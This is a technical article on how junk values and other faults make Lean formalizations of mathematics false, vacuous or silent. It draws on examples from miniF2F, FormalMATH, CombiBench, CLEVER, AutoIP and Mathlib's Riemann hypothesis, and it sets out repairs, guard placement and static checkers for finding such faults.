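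Another problem quoted in the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues is to find all positive integers k and n such that 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ divides k⁴ + n². The only answer is k = 2, n = 4, where 49 − 81 = −32 and 16 + 16 = 32. The formal statement is that the divisibility holds exactly for this pair. It is false because 49 − 81 is 0 on the natural numbers, and 0 divides only itself, not 32. No other pair satisfies the formal divisibility either, because wherever the subtraction truncates, the divisor is 0 and k⁴ + n² is positive, and elsewhere the arithmetic is the same as on paper.

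The same audit describes a word problem with P = t² − 12t + 180 on day t, for t from 1 to 6. It asks for the day on which P is 160, and the answer is t = 2, since 4 − 24 + 180 = 160. In Lean, t² − 12t truncates to 0 on all six days, so P is always 180. The formal claim that P = 160 exactly when t = 2 therefore fails on day 2. It holds on the other five days because both sides are false, so testing it at t = 1 or t = 3 would not reveal the error.

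Rounding causes the same kind of failure. In the earlier example of untyped numerals, it makes 9 the least n with 1/2 < n/9 in Lean, instead of 5.

In these examples the junk value affects what the theorem claims about the intended inputs. A junk value can also let unintended inputs satisfy a hypothesis. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reviews miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems, and discusses one that gives a real number r with ∛r + 1/∛r = 3 and asks for r³ + 1/r³, which is 5778. In ordinary mathematics r must be positive, since both terms are negative when r is.

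The formal version writes the cube root as r to the power 1/3. For a negative base, Mathlib takes the real part of the complex power, so (−8)^(1/3) is 1, whereas the usual real cube root is −2. As a result, some negative numbers satisfy the hypothesis, such as r = −(3 + √5)³, which is about −143.6. Its 1/3 power is about 2.618, the reciprocal of that is about 0.382, and the two add up to 3. But r³ + 1/r³ is negative, so it cannot be 5778. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* includes a formal proof that negative r gives a counterexample. Kimina Prover, an AI prover, proved the corrected statement.

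A wider hypothesis does not always make the theorem false. It can leave a true theorem with more cases to prove. In *ProverBench*, a Zulip thread that Rute (2025) started, Deming Xu described failing to get a DeepSeek model to prove another miniF2F problem:

2 + 1/(1 + 1/(2 + 2/(3 + x))) = 144/53 implies x = 3/4.

On paper, one clears the fractions and solves for x. Lean's tactic for clearing fractions needs proofs that the denominators are nonzero, and the statement has no such guards. A proof has to deal separately with the three values of x at which some denominator vanishes:

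| x | Denominator that is 0 | Left side in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3 + x | 8/3 |
| −4 | 2 + 2/(3 + x) | 3 |
| −11/3 | 1 + 1/(2 + 2/(3 + x)) | 2 |

None of these equals 144/53, so the theorem is true, and Xu eventually proved it by splitting into cases. Its truth in Lean depends on the number on the right. With 3 in place of 144/53, the equation would have no solution in ordinary mathematics, but x = −4 would solve it in Lean.

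### Statements that become silent

A silent statement is true and may take real work to prove, but it does not apply to some of the cases its author wanted to cover. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (Clason, Helin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean library written by AI agents, and one of the library's lemmas is an example. Inverse problems involve reconstructing a cause from indirect measurements, and their theory relies heavily on infinite-dimensional spaces. The lemma states that if U and V are subspaces of a Hilbert space (a space with lengths and angles, possibly of infinite dimension), U is finite-dimensional and dim U < dim V, then V contains a nonzero vector perpendicular to all of U.

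The agents first wrote the hypothesis as

```lean
Module.finrank 𝕜 U < Module.finrank 𝕜 V
```

`Module.finrank` returns 0 for an infinite-dimensional space. A lemma which assumes that U has smaller `finrank` than V therefore never applies when V is infinite-dimensional, since no natural number is less than 0. For example, if U is a line and V is the whole of an infinite-dimensional space, the hypothesis is 1 < ∞ on paper, which is true, but 1 < 0 in Lean.

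A junk value of 0 for `finrank` on the right of < makes the hypothesis false. On the left, it could make the hypothesis true when it shouldn't be, but the lemma prevents this by requiring U to be finite-dimensional. Without that requirement, U could be the whole infinite-dimensional space and V a line inside it. The hypothesis would then be 0 < 1, but no nonzero vector of V is perpendicular to U, so the lemma could be disproved.

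Clason and colleagues consider this error hard to catch. The lemma is not vacuous, since many finite-dimensional V satisfy the hypothesis, so it would have passed their automatic vacuity tests. Tracing each hypothesis back to the original text would not help either, because this one does correspond to a hypothesis there. The distortion comes from a library function with a familiar meaning. They replaced the comparison with one that covers infinite dimensions as well as finite ones.

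In the extreme case, a hypothesis can never hold and the statement is silent about everything. In the miniF2F problem mathd_algebra_275, the fourth root of 11, raised to the power 3x − 3, is 1/5, and the task is to find another power of the same root. The formal version wrote the root as 11 to the power `1 / 4`. As in `x ^ (1/2)`, the exponent rounds down to 0, so the "root" is 1. Every power of 1 is 1, so the hypothesis becomes 1 = 1/5. In the thread Rute began, Thomas Zhu reported that a single tactic proves the theorem by simplifying this hypothesis to a contradiction. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover trained by reinforcement learning, had found such a proof, and Kimina Prover had not. The conclusion contains the same faulty root and becomes 1 = 121/25, so the theorem would be false if the hypothesis could hold.

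A guard can also make a theorem silent. *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (2026) describes a program that computes the derivative of a formula and proves the result correct under side conditions, such as that each denominator is nonzero. For 1/(x − x), the side condition is x − x ≠ 0, which never holds. The theorem is therefore true but covers no value of x, even though in Lean the function and its derivative are 0 everywhere. The paper checks for such cases by evaluating 433 side conditions at 4,000 points between −20 and 20. All but one held at one or more of these points. The exception came from a logarithm whose argument included the factor 84 + (−84).

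### Other ways a statement can go wrong

Junk values are one of several causes of misformalization. A useful test for them is whether the fault appears only at inputs where some operation in the statement is undefined in ordinary mathematics. If the fault appears at any other input, guarding against undefined operations will not remove it.

DeepSeek's benchmark ProverBench has a problem about the product of k² + 1 for k from 1 to p − 1, where p is prime. The formal statement contains the natural-number subtraction p − 1, which never truncates because a prime is at least 2, but the statement is still false. The original problem gives one remainder for primes congruent to 3 modulo 4 and another for primes congruent to 1 modulo 4. The formal version gives the second remainder for every prime not congruent to 3, including p = 2. In the thread that Rute began, Niels Voss showed that Lean can refute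 the statement at p = 2. In a neighbouring problem, the z in the conclusion was unrelated to the z in the hypothesis, because Lean had silently introduced a new variable with the same name. That problem has no undefined operation either.

A formal statement can go wrong at 0 without involving a junk value. In an early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, one hypothesis was meant to say that N is the smallest period of an infinite word, but it required that no number below N be a period. Shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is always a period and the hypothesis is false for every positive N. Ammanamanchi and colleagues show how a prover can derive a contradiction from it and then prove anything. Substituting 0 would have revealed the error, although nothing in the statement is undefined there.

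Dropping a hypothesis makes a theorem more general, so it is at least as hard to prove as before and may be false. Ammanamanchi and colleagues class dropped hypotheses with missing parts of a conclusion, as errors that typically make a problem easier, but only a missing part of the conclusion leaves less to prove. Another early CombiBench problem stated that joining 997 points in the plane in pairs gives at least 1,991 different midpoints, but did not require the points to be different. The statement is false because all the points could coincide, giving only one midpoint.

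The audit's main example of a dropped hypothesis is harmless. The example is an exercise from Axler's linear algebra textbook, which is to find, for a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V, a subspace U that meets the kernel of T only in 0 and has the same image under T as all of V. The formal version omits "finite-dimensional", so it is more general than the exercise. It is still true, although the audit states that it need not be. In any vector space, the kernel has a complementary subspace (in infinite dimensions this uses the axiom of choice, which Lean has), and U can be that complement.

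Some statements combine two faults. Another textbook exercise in the audit asks for a proof that

(a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ)² ≤ (1·a₁² + … + n·aₙ²) · (b₁²/1 + … + bₙ²/n).

The formal version numbers the terms from 0, so its last factor includes b₀²/0. With a single term and a₀ = b₀ = 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0 · 0, so the theorem is false. A different value for 1/0 would not make it true, because the other factor on the right is also 0. The author's mistake was in the numbering, which also caused the division by zero.

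The distinction matters mainly for choosing a repair. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, a language-model judge treats a junk-value failure and a missing hypothesis as separate grounds for marking a statement incorrect. Other errors may well be more common. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a set of 161 problems in which an AI system writes a formal specification and a program in Lean and proves the program correct. They judged 80 of the benchmark's own specifications flawed. The most common error in the Lean code, found in 15 problems, was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q".

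### Why false statements matter as much as easy ones

An easy proof of a famous-looking theorem attracts attention. A false statement usually produces only a failed proof attempt, and the failure alone doesn't show whether the statement is false or just hard to prove.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured the effect on scores by giving two small provers 20 benchmark statements that had mechanically proven defects and were unprovable as written. Neither prover solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements by hand, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. Twenty problems are too few to estimate the size of the effect on a whole benchmark, and most of the corrected problems were still too hard for these provers. But false statements clearly lower a prover's score and weakened ones raise it, so the total score on a benchmark that contains both can look plausible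 without revealing either error.

Attempting a proof is more likely to expose a false statement than one that is too easy, because a failed proof gives someone a reason to recheck the statement. Sosso and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write programs for CLEVER's specifications and prove them correct. Of the 81 entries they classed as flawed, Claude reported a fault in 44. In another 34, it proved a program correct against the faulty specification, which happened more often when the fault made the specification weaker.

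A false statement can also do harm outside its own problem. Authors often state a lemma, put `sorry` where the proof should be, and use the lemma in later work. Lean gives a warning but lets later theorems cite the lemma. Suppose the lemma is FormalMATH 5164, which implies that 2 belongs to N. An easy calculation in Lean shows that 2 does not belong to N. A prover can derive any statement from this contradiction, so every later theorem in the file becomes easy to prove.

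## Writing statements that exclude the undefined cases

A guard handles an undefined case by excluding the inputs that produce it. This works for 1/0, which has no value in ordinary mathematics. It fails for FormalMATH 5164, the problem about the sets M and N, where Lean truncates b² − 4b at b = 1, 2 and 3. The guard for that subtraction, 4b ≤ b², excludes exactly these three values of b, so N would still lack 1 and 2 and the theorem would still be false.

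In their audit, Ammanamanchi and colleagues similarly distinguish statements that leave something out, which need an addition, from statements that encode the problem wrongly, which need a correction. The best choice is therefore a type or a form of the formula in which the undefined case cannot arise, then a relational predicate, and a guard only when neither is available.

### Changing the type or the form

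Subtraction never truncates on the integers, but the numbers have to become integers before the subtraction takes place:

```lean
example : ((2 - 3 : ℕ) : ℤ) = 0 := by norm_num   -- subtracts, then converts
example : (2 : ℤ) - 3 = -1 := by norm_num        -- converts, then subtracts
```

If `a` and `b` are natural-number variables, `(a - b : ℤ)` converts both to integers and then subtracts. Lean displays this as `↑a - ↑b`. It displays `↑(a - b)` when the truncated natural-number subtraction happens before the conversion. The position of the arrow is worth checking whenever a statement mixes natural numbers and integers.

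The problem about 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ dividing k⁴ + n² needs this repair:

```lean
-- before: false, because 49 - 81 is 0
theorem before (k n : ℕ) (hk : 0 < k) (hn : 0 < n) :
    7 ^ k - 3 ^ n ∣ k ^ 4 + n ^ 2 ↔ k = 2 ∧ n = 4 := by sorry

-- after: at k = 2, n = 4 the divisor is -32, which divides 32
theorem after (k n : ℕ) (hk : 0 < k) (hn : 0 < n) :
    (7 : ℤ) ^ k - 3 ^ n ∣ (k : ℤ) ^ 4 + n ^ 2 ↔ k = 2 ∧ n = 4 := by sorry
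```

An equation can often do without subtraction altogether. On the natural numbers, a − b = c also holds when a < b and c = 0, but a = b + c does not. Moving the subtracted term to the other side repairs the set N:

```lean
{n : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ n = b ^ 2 - 4 * b + 5}    -- before: 5, 10, 17, …
{n : ℕ | ∃ b : ℕ, 0 < b ∧ n + 4 * b = b ^ 2 + 5}    -- after: 1, 2, 5, 10, 17, …
```

These changes rarely make a proof harder, and they can make it easier. Lean's `ring` tactic, which is used for algebraic identities, proves (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b² in one step on the integers. It fails on the natural numbers, although the identity still holds, because truncated subtraction does not satisfy the laws that the tactic uses.

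Fractions with known denominators allow a similar rearrangement. The benchmark problem that asks for the least n with 1/2 < n/9 becomes correct if the author multiplies both sides by 18, or makes the fractions rational:

```lean
IsLeast {n : ℕ | 1 / 2 < n / 9} 5          -- before: false, the least element is 9
IsLeast {n : ℕ | 9 < 2 * n} 5              -- after
IsLeast {n : ℕ | (1 / 2 : ℚ) < n / 9} 5    -- also correct
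```

Clearing a variable denominator does not exclude the case where it is zero. The equation a/b = c becomes a = c·b, which at b = 0 reduces to a = 0, whatever c is. That condition was not part of the original equation. With an inequality, multiplying by b also reverses the direction if b is negative. In both cases, the statement still needs a hypothesis restricting b.

Types that leave out the bad inputs, such as Mathlib's `ℕ+` for the positive integers, have junk values of their own. In `ℕ+`, 2 − 3 is 1, since there is no 0 to return. Fewer library lemmas apply to these types as well. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe trying to index the terms of a series by `ℕ+` and giving up, because converting between `ℕ+` and ℕ was awkward and some basic lemmas for `ℕ+` were missing. They instead used functions on all of ℕ and ignored the value at 0.

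In *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, a guide to stating olympiad problems, Myers likewise prefers the ordinary number types with a hypothesis such as `0 < n`, but makes an exception for the domain of an unknown function. Suppose a problem asks for every function f on the positive reals that satisfies some equation, and the answer is f(x) = 1/x. If the formal f takes all real numbers, the equation does not constrain f(−1), so f(−1) can be anything and the claim that f is the function 1/x is false. Giving f the positive reals as its domain removes these extra values.

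Myers also numbers sequences from 0, as Lean does, and adjusts the formulas to match. The formal version of the textbook inequality with b₁²/1 + … + bₙ²/n lacked this adjustment. It divided by the index i when it should have divided by i + 1. If i has type `Fin n`, the divisor should be `((i : ℕ) + 1)`, because addition in `Fin n` wraps around and the last i + 1 would be 0.

### Stating that a value exists

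For operations such as infinite sums and derivatives, Mathlib has relational predicates, which state that a value exists and what it is. Changing the type does not help with these operations, because it cannot give a divergent series a sum or a function a derivative at a jump. It does help with cardinalities and dimensions, where a larger type can include infinite values.

| With a junk value | Without one | What the proof must also establish |
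|---|---|---|
| `∑' i, f i = a` | `HasSum f a` | the series has an unconditional sum |
| `deriv f x = c` | `HasDerivAt f c x` | f is differentiable at x |
| `sInf s = n` on ℕ | `IsLeast s n` | s is not empty |
| `s.ncard = n` | `s.encard = n` | s is finite |
| `Module.finrank K V = n` | `Module.rank K V = n` | V is finite-dimensional |

In every row, the two versions differ only when the value on the right is 0. If `deriv f x = 5`, then f is differentiable at x, since otherwise the derivative would be 0. The same reasoning applies to a sum equal to 5 or a set with `ncard` 5. The shorter form is therefore enough when the stated value is a specific nonzero number, although the reader has to know the junk value to see this.

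Zeros, inequalities and equations between two such expressions are where the replacement matters. The following repairs apply to three statements that junk values made easy or trivial:

```lean
-- before: provable, because the series diverges
∑' n : ℕ, (1 : ℝ) / (n + 1) ≤ 1
-- after: false, as on paper
∃ a : ℝ, HasSum (fun n : ℕ => (1 : ℝ) / (n + 1)) a ∧ a ≤ 1

-- before: holds for a step function
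∀ x, deriv f x = 0
-- after: holds only for constant functions
∀ x, HasDerivAt f 0 x

-- before: holds if no n has the property P
sInf {n : ℕ | P n} ≤ 10
-- after
∃ n, IsLeast {n : ℕ | P n} n ∧ n ≤ 10
```

`IsLeast s n` means that n belongs to s and is no larger than any other member. It suits the natural numbers, where every nonempty set has a least member. It can be too strong for the reals, because the open interval from 0 to 1 has infimum 0 but no least member. `IsGLB`, which states that a number is the greatest lower bound, is the right predicate in such cases.

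The extra proof effort varies. A single library lemma derives `∑' i, f i = a` from `HasSum f a`, but the other direction requires a separate proof of convergence, which may be the hardest part of the problem. Derivatives require less extra work. Mathlib's rule for the `deriv` of a sum f + g requires proofs that f and g are differentiable, whereas the `HasDerivAt` rule derives the result for f + g from the corresponding facts about f and g, which already include differentiability.

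Relational predicates are also clumsy in long formulas. An author can write `∑'` in the middle of an expression, but `HasSum` is a proposition, so each sum needs its own name. A common compromise is to keep `∑'` and assert convergence next to it, as in `Summable f ∧ ∑' i, f i ≤ 1`. For integrals, the author can likewise assert integrability next to the claim about the value.

A library can state a result both as a relation and as an equation. Mathlib's *The Euler Product for the Riemann Zeta Function and Dirichlet L-Series* does this for Euler's formula, which writes the zeta function as a product over the primes. One version uses the relational `HasProd`, and the other is an equation with the infinite product. Loeffler and Stoll also provide both forms for L-series. Their `LSeries` returns 0 when the series does not converge absolutely, and they added `LSeriesHasSum` and `LSeriesSummable`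 for statements about convergence.

An equation between two limits can also hold in Lean because neither limit exists. Mathlib's limit function returns the same arbitrary element for every real sequence that has no limit. On paper, Meiburg and colleagues' theorem equates two limits, one of an error rate and one of a relative entropy. Their formal theorem instead says that there is a number, `rate`, to which both sequences tend, so its proof has to show that both converge.

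The author still has to pick the right kind of convergence. `HasSum` with the value log 2 is false for the alternating harmonic series, because `HasSum` ignores the order of the terms. The correct statement is that the partial sums tend to log 2:

```lean
Filter.Tendsto (fun N => ∑ n ∈ Finset.range N, (-1 : ℝ) ^ n / (n + 1))
  Filter.atTop (nhds (Real.log 2))
```

The drawback of larger types of values is weaker arithmetic. `Set.encard` takes values in the natural numbers with infinity added, where ∞ + 1 = ∞ + 2, so terms do not cancel as usual. Subtraction again needs a convention, which sets ∞ − ∞ to 0. Comparisons usually cause less trouble, and Clason and colleagues repaired their dimension-counting lemma by replacing `finrank` with `rank` on both sides of the inequality. For olympiad problems, Myers advises against `Set.ncard` because of its junk value. If a set is finite by construction,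 Myers recommends `Finset`, the type of finite sets, whose size is always a natural number. If the solver has to prove that the set is finite, a cardinal is better.

### Placing a guard

Some undefined cases remain, most often a variable denominator. According to Myers, a division in an informal hypothesis carries an implicit hypothesis that the denominator is not zero. The formal version has to make it explicit, and the logical connective depends on the quantifier. Under "there exists", a guard needs "and":

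```lean
-- no such x, as intended
example : ¬ ∃ x : ℚ, x ≠ 0 ∧ 1 / x = 0 := by simp
-- true at x = 0
example : ∃ x : ℚ, x ≠ 0 → 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

The second statement is true because its premise, x ≠ 0, is false at x = 0, and an implication with a false premise is true. The guard is supposed to exclude x = 0, but it makes 0 a witness whatever follows the arrow.

Under "for all", the guard should be the hypothesis of an implication. With "and" instead, the statement "for all x, x ≠ 0 and x · (1/x) = 1" is false because it asserts that every x is nonzero. Lean's short notation uses the correct connective for each quantifier: `∃ x ≠ 0, …` expands to "and", and `∀ x ≠ 0, …` expands to an implication.

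A hypothesis with its own quantifier needs its own guard. In the FormalMATH problem about a sequence whose terms over the divisors of n add up to 2ⁿ, the hypothesis fails at n = 0. The conclusion also mentions an n, but a guard on that one does not help:

```lean
-- before: vacuous, because h is impossible at m = 0
theorem before (a : ℕ → ℤ) (h : ∀ m : ℕ, ∑ d ∈ m.divisors, a d = 2 ^ m)
    (n : ℕ) (hn : 0 < n) : (n : ℤ) ∣ a n := by sorry

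-- after
theorem after (a : ℕ → ℤ) (h : ∀ m : ℕ, 0 < m → ∑ d ∈ m.divisors, a d = 2 ^ m)
    (n : ℕ) (hn : 0 < n) : (n : ℤ) ∣ a n := by sorry
```

The new condition weakens the hypothesis, which makes the theorem stronger. Adding 0 < N′ in the same position fixes the CombiBench problem about the smallest period of an infinite word.

A statement with nested fractions needs to require that each denominator is nonzero. In the miniF2F equation 2 + 1/(1 + 1/(2 + 2/(3 + x))) = 144/53, the condition x ≠ −3 ensures this only for the innermost of the three denominators.

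Suprema and infima need particular care. In `⨆ x < (-3 : ℝ), x`, every x that fails the condition contributes the default value 0, so the supremum is 0. Putting the condition into the type of the index avoids this, so `⨆ x : {x : ℝ // x < -3}, (x : ℝ)` is −3. The first pattern is harmless in some other types. Meiburg and colleagues' theorem takes an infimum over states σ that satisfy a condition, but its relative entropy has a type that includes infinity, and the infimum of an empty collection in that type is infinity. States that fail the condition therefore contribute infinity, which cannot lower the result.

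### Guards that exclude too much

Adding a guard to every operation without checking whether it is needed can make a theorem trivial or vacuous. A standard formula for the distance between two natural numbers is (a − b) + (b − a), which relies on truncation to make at least one of the differences 0. If an author guards the first subtraction with b ≤ a and the second with a ≤ b, the theorem covers only the case a = b, where the distance is 0. If the inequalities are strict, the guards contradict each other and the theorem is vacuous.

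A guard can also be too strong. The square root needs 0 ≤ x, so the guard 0 < x drops the valid case x = 0. For 1/x, the guard 0 < x drops all the negative numbers, so a prover can get full credit for a theorem that covers only half of the cases the author meant.

Adding a hypothesis that excludes only undefined inputs does not weaken the ordinary theorem. The hypothesis may be unnecessary, as c ≠ 0 is in (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, and if it were included in a library lemma, every later user would still have to prove that c is nonzero. This matters less for a competition problem or a conjecture, which has few later users. In the discussion that Boldt started, Etienne Marion suggested that anyone in doubt can always add the hypotheses they would expect in ordinary mathematics.

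### The zeta function at 1

Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis contains a guard of this unnecessary but harmless kind. For complex numbers s with real part greater than 1, the zeta function ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and it extends to every other complex number except s = 1, near which it grows without limit. It is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Mathlib's definition, `RiemannHypothesis`, is equivalent to the following formula, which has the same conditions in a different order:

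```lean
∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) →
  riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

Lean computes −2(n + 1) in the complex numbers because s is complex, and `1 / 2` is one half rather than 0 because `s.re` is real, so both expressions have their intended values. The condition s ≠ 1 excludes the undefined case.

Loeffler first announced a version without that guard. As Loeffler and Stoll recount, Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that Lean must assign some value to ζ(1). Nobody had chosen this value or knew what it was. If it were 0, then s = 1 would be a zero with real part 1, and the formal hypothesis would be trivially false.

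It comes from a division by zero inside the definition. Loeffler and Stoll begin with a function Λ₀ that has an ordinary value at every complex s. They then set

Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s)

and multiply by g(s) = π^(s/2)/Γ(s/2), where Γ is the gamma function, to obtain ζ(s), apart from a correction at s = 0. At s = 1, the term 1/(1 − s) is 1/0, so Lean replaces it with 0. Since g(1) = 1, the junk value is Λ₀(1) − 1.

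To find that number, compare ζ(s) with the term that disappears. Near s = 1, ζ(s) is close to 1/(s − 1) + γ, where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The missing term contributes g(s)/(s − 1), which is close to 1/(s − 1) + (γ + log 4π)/2. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the infinite parts and leaves

γ − (γ + log 4π)/2 = (γ − log 4π)/2 ≈ −0.977.

The original statement was therefore correct by luck. Loeffler and Stoll call the computation lengthy and delicate, and they added a theorem about the behaviour of ζ near 1 to Mathlib specifically for it. With the guard, a reader can see that s = 1 is excluded without knowing what Lean returns there.

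The guard s ≠ 1 also takes nothing away from the Riemann hypothesis, which ordinarily makes no claim about s = 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a web page that removes the clauses one at a time, includes a Lean proof that the statements with and without the guard are equivalent. The clause excluding −2, −4, −6 and so on is necessary, because those numbers are genuine zeros and s = −2 would otherwise be a counterexample.

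The wording became important in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof and the statement separately in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog. Volunteers put the statement in a file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`, including the guard. The tools could not confirm that Mathlib's definition expresses Riemann's conjecture, so the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had examined the definition.

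Alpöge's release also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ whose terms have coefficients given by a character χ. Only the trivial character, χ = 1, leads to an infinite value at s = 1. One of the release's theorems says that L(χ, s) is not 0 when the real part of s exceeds 1/2, with the guard

```lean
χ ≠ 1 ∨ s ≠ 1
```

This guard excludes only the combination of the trivial character and s = 1. The simpler guard `s ≠ 1` would also have excluded L(χ, 1) for every other character, and Loeffler and Stoll's proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions depends on those values being nonzero.

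No guard works for the extended Riemann hypothesis, a further generalization that concerns the Dedekind zeta function of each number field. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, part of a collection of formal conjectures, deliberately omits it. Mathlib defines these functions only by their series, and where the series does not converge absolutely, the sum is 0. The obvious formal statement counts each of those points as a zero, so it is provably false. A guard that restricts s to the region of convergence would remove the false zeros, but the function has no zeros there, so the statement would be vacuously true. The hypothesis cannot be stated correctly until Mathlib has a definition that extends the function beyond its series.

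### AutoIP's policy

An author who also controls the definitions can avoid introducing new junk values. In AutoIP, their library on inverse problems, Clason and colleagues aim to define each new function only on its natural domain. Where a statement uses one of Mathlib's total functions, they add hypotheses that rule out its junk values.

They came to this partly through the Moore–Penrose inverse of a bounded linear map T between Hilbert spaces. Given y, the inverse returns the best approximate solution of Tx = y, meaning the shortest x among those that bring Tx closest to y. In infinite dimensions, some y have no closest Tx, so the inverse is undefined there. The AI agents that wrote the library first made it a total function of type `F → E`, with y in F and x in E, and gave it the value 0 wherever the inverse is undefined.

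The true inverse is linear on its domain, but this function need not be linear on all of F. Take a y outside the domain and a d inside it whose inverse is not 0. Then y + d is also outside, so its value is 0, while the values at y and d add up to something else. Every use of linearity therefore needed a proof that the input was in the domain. In the current version, the type includes the domain:

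```lean
noncomputable def moorePenrose [CompleteSpace E] (T : E →L[𝕜] F) : F →ₗ.[𝕜] E :=
  ⟨mpDomain T, moorePenroseLinear T⟩
```

The arrow with a dot denotes a linear map defined only on part of F. Linearity is now part of the object, and applying the inverse to y requires a proof that y belongs to the domain. An AI reviewer had accepted the first version. By the time Clason and colleagues changed it, so much of the library depended on it that the repair took several hours of agent computing time.

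The policy accepts longer proofs to avoid junk values, the opposite of the trade-off behind Mathlib's conventions. Clason and colleagues acknowledge that junk values are convenient for people who write proofs by hand, but they consider the extra length of little consequence in AutoIP because AI agents write its proofs and people check only its statements. They also report that the mathematician Scott Armstrong, who has published instructions for agents that formalize research papers, forbids new definitions from introducing junk values.

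Adding hypotheses increases the chance that some of them conflict. AutoIP therefore requires two proved examples for every statement, one where the hypotheses hold and one where they fail.

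## Scanning statements with static checkers and language models

Even a careful author can overlook a division of the wrong type. Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, describes a case from a project on the prime number theorem. GitHub Copilot translated an inequality into Lean, but made the exponent in n^(3/2) a division of natural numbers, which rounds 3/2 down to 1 and turns the term into n. Tao reviewed the translation and missed the error because the statement compiled and looked right. AlphaProof, an AI prover, proved the wrong inequality before anyone noticed.

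A static checker is a program that inspects a statement, without proving it, for operations that lack a guard. Language models can also look for differences of any kind between a statement and the original problem.

### How a static checker works

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote the checkers for their audit in Lean, which gives them access to Lean's own reading of a statement. They work in five steps:

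1. Lean elaborates the statement, which means that it works out the type of every expression and fills in whatever the notation leaves out.
2. The checker goes through the result and stops at each division, remainder, natural-number subtraction, root or logarithm.
3. It builds the guard that the operation needs, such as b ≠ 0 for a/b, or b ≤ a for a − b on the natural numbers.
4. It tries to prove the guard with three tactics. `assumption` looks for the guard among the hypotheses, `simp` simplifies it with library lemmas, and `omega` does linear arithmetic on integers and natural numbers.
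5. If all three fail, it reports the operation.

Here is a small theorem to try this on:

```lean
theorem demo (a b : ℕ) (x : ℝ) (hb : 0 < b) :
    a % b - 1 < b ∧ Real.sqrt (x - 2) ≤ |x| := by sorry
```

| Operation | Guard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `a % b` | b ≠ 0 | `omega` proves it from `hb` |
| `a % b - 1` | 1 ≤ a % b | no proof, so the checker reports it |
| `x - 2` | none, because x is real | nothing to check |
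| `Real.sqrt (x - 2)` | 0 ≤ x − 2 | no proof, so the checker reports it |

Both reports are accurate, since a % b can be 0 and x can be less than 2, but the theorem is still true. When the subtraction truncates, the result is 0, which is less than b, as −1 would be. When x is less than 2, the root is 0, which is at most |x|. A finding means only that a junk value can occur, and someone still has to work out whether it matters.

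The checker also reports some operations that can never go wrong, because the tactics prove only about 60% of valid guards. For example, p − 1 never truncates when p is prime, but `omega` cannot prove this because it does not use the fact that a prime is at least 2. The checker also cannot detect a guard that is part of another definition.

In the tool's documentation, *ATP Checkers*, Shashi456 explains that a checker that fails to prove b ≠ 0 then tries to prove b = 0. If it succeeds, the finding's label changes from "maybe" to "proven". Even then, the theorem may be true. For example, a/0 = 0 is true in Lean.

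A guard can also be part of the claim. In the discussion that Rute started, Myers explained that a problem that requires a proof about a quotient also implicitly requires a proof that the denominator is not zero. The formal conclusion then has the form `x ≠ 0 ∧ 1 / x = x`, and the checker accepts the left half as a guard for the right half. It ignores that guard if the whole conjunction is negated, because an earlier version had suppressed real warnings in such positions. This is overcautious here, because the conjunction is false at x = 0 whatever 1/0 is, so neither it nor its negation depends on the junk value.

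Rounding needs a different test, because b ≠ 0 does not make a division exact. One checker looks for inexact divisions of literal numbers, such as 1/4 or Tao's 3/2. In the same discussion, Thomas Zhu suggested disabling division on ℕ and ℤ altogether when a language model writes the statements. A stray 1/4 would then cause a compile error, but so would every division that the author meant to round down.

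A lack of warnings is weak evidence that a statement is right, because none of the 13 checkers in the documentation covers infinite sums, derivatives, integrals, suprema or dimensions. For example, the false claim that 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is at most 1 contains only one operation they check, the division by n + 1, and that denominator is never zero, so they would not flag it. They would also have missed the `finrank` error in AutoIP.

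An author can also remove a warning without fixing the statement. Reports include a suggested repair, such as adding the hypothesis b ≠ 0. Following such a suggestion in FormalMATH 5164 would remove the subtraction warning but leave the theorem false.

### How often to warn

Lean users had discussed a similar tool two years before the audit. In *not understanding deliberate error with `ring` over ℕ*, rzeta0 (2024) asked about (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b², the identity that `ring` cannot prove on the natural numbers although it holds there. Yaël Dillies replied by proposing a linter, a program that checks code as people write it, that would flag any total function used without a hypothesis excluding its junk values, including the subtraction in this identity.

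Damiano Testa already had a prototype, papercut, that warned at every subtraction on ℕ and every division on ℕ or ℤ, whether guarded or not. Testa said that making it aware of context was possible but tricky. *An introduction to linters* (Testa, 2025) still lists papercut as a prototype and describes how hard it is to make the warnings helpful without being a nuisance, because people teaching a course and people contributing to Mathlib expect different things. For example, a beginner may want every warning, but a Mathlib contributor who has deliberately left the guard off (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c does not.

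### What the checkers found

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their checkers on 13 published versions of five benchmarks. These are the totals, with eight of the versions shown separately:

| Benchmark and version | Entries | Findings | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
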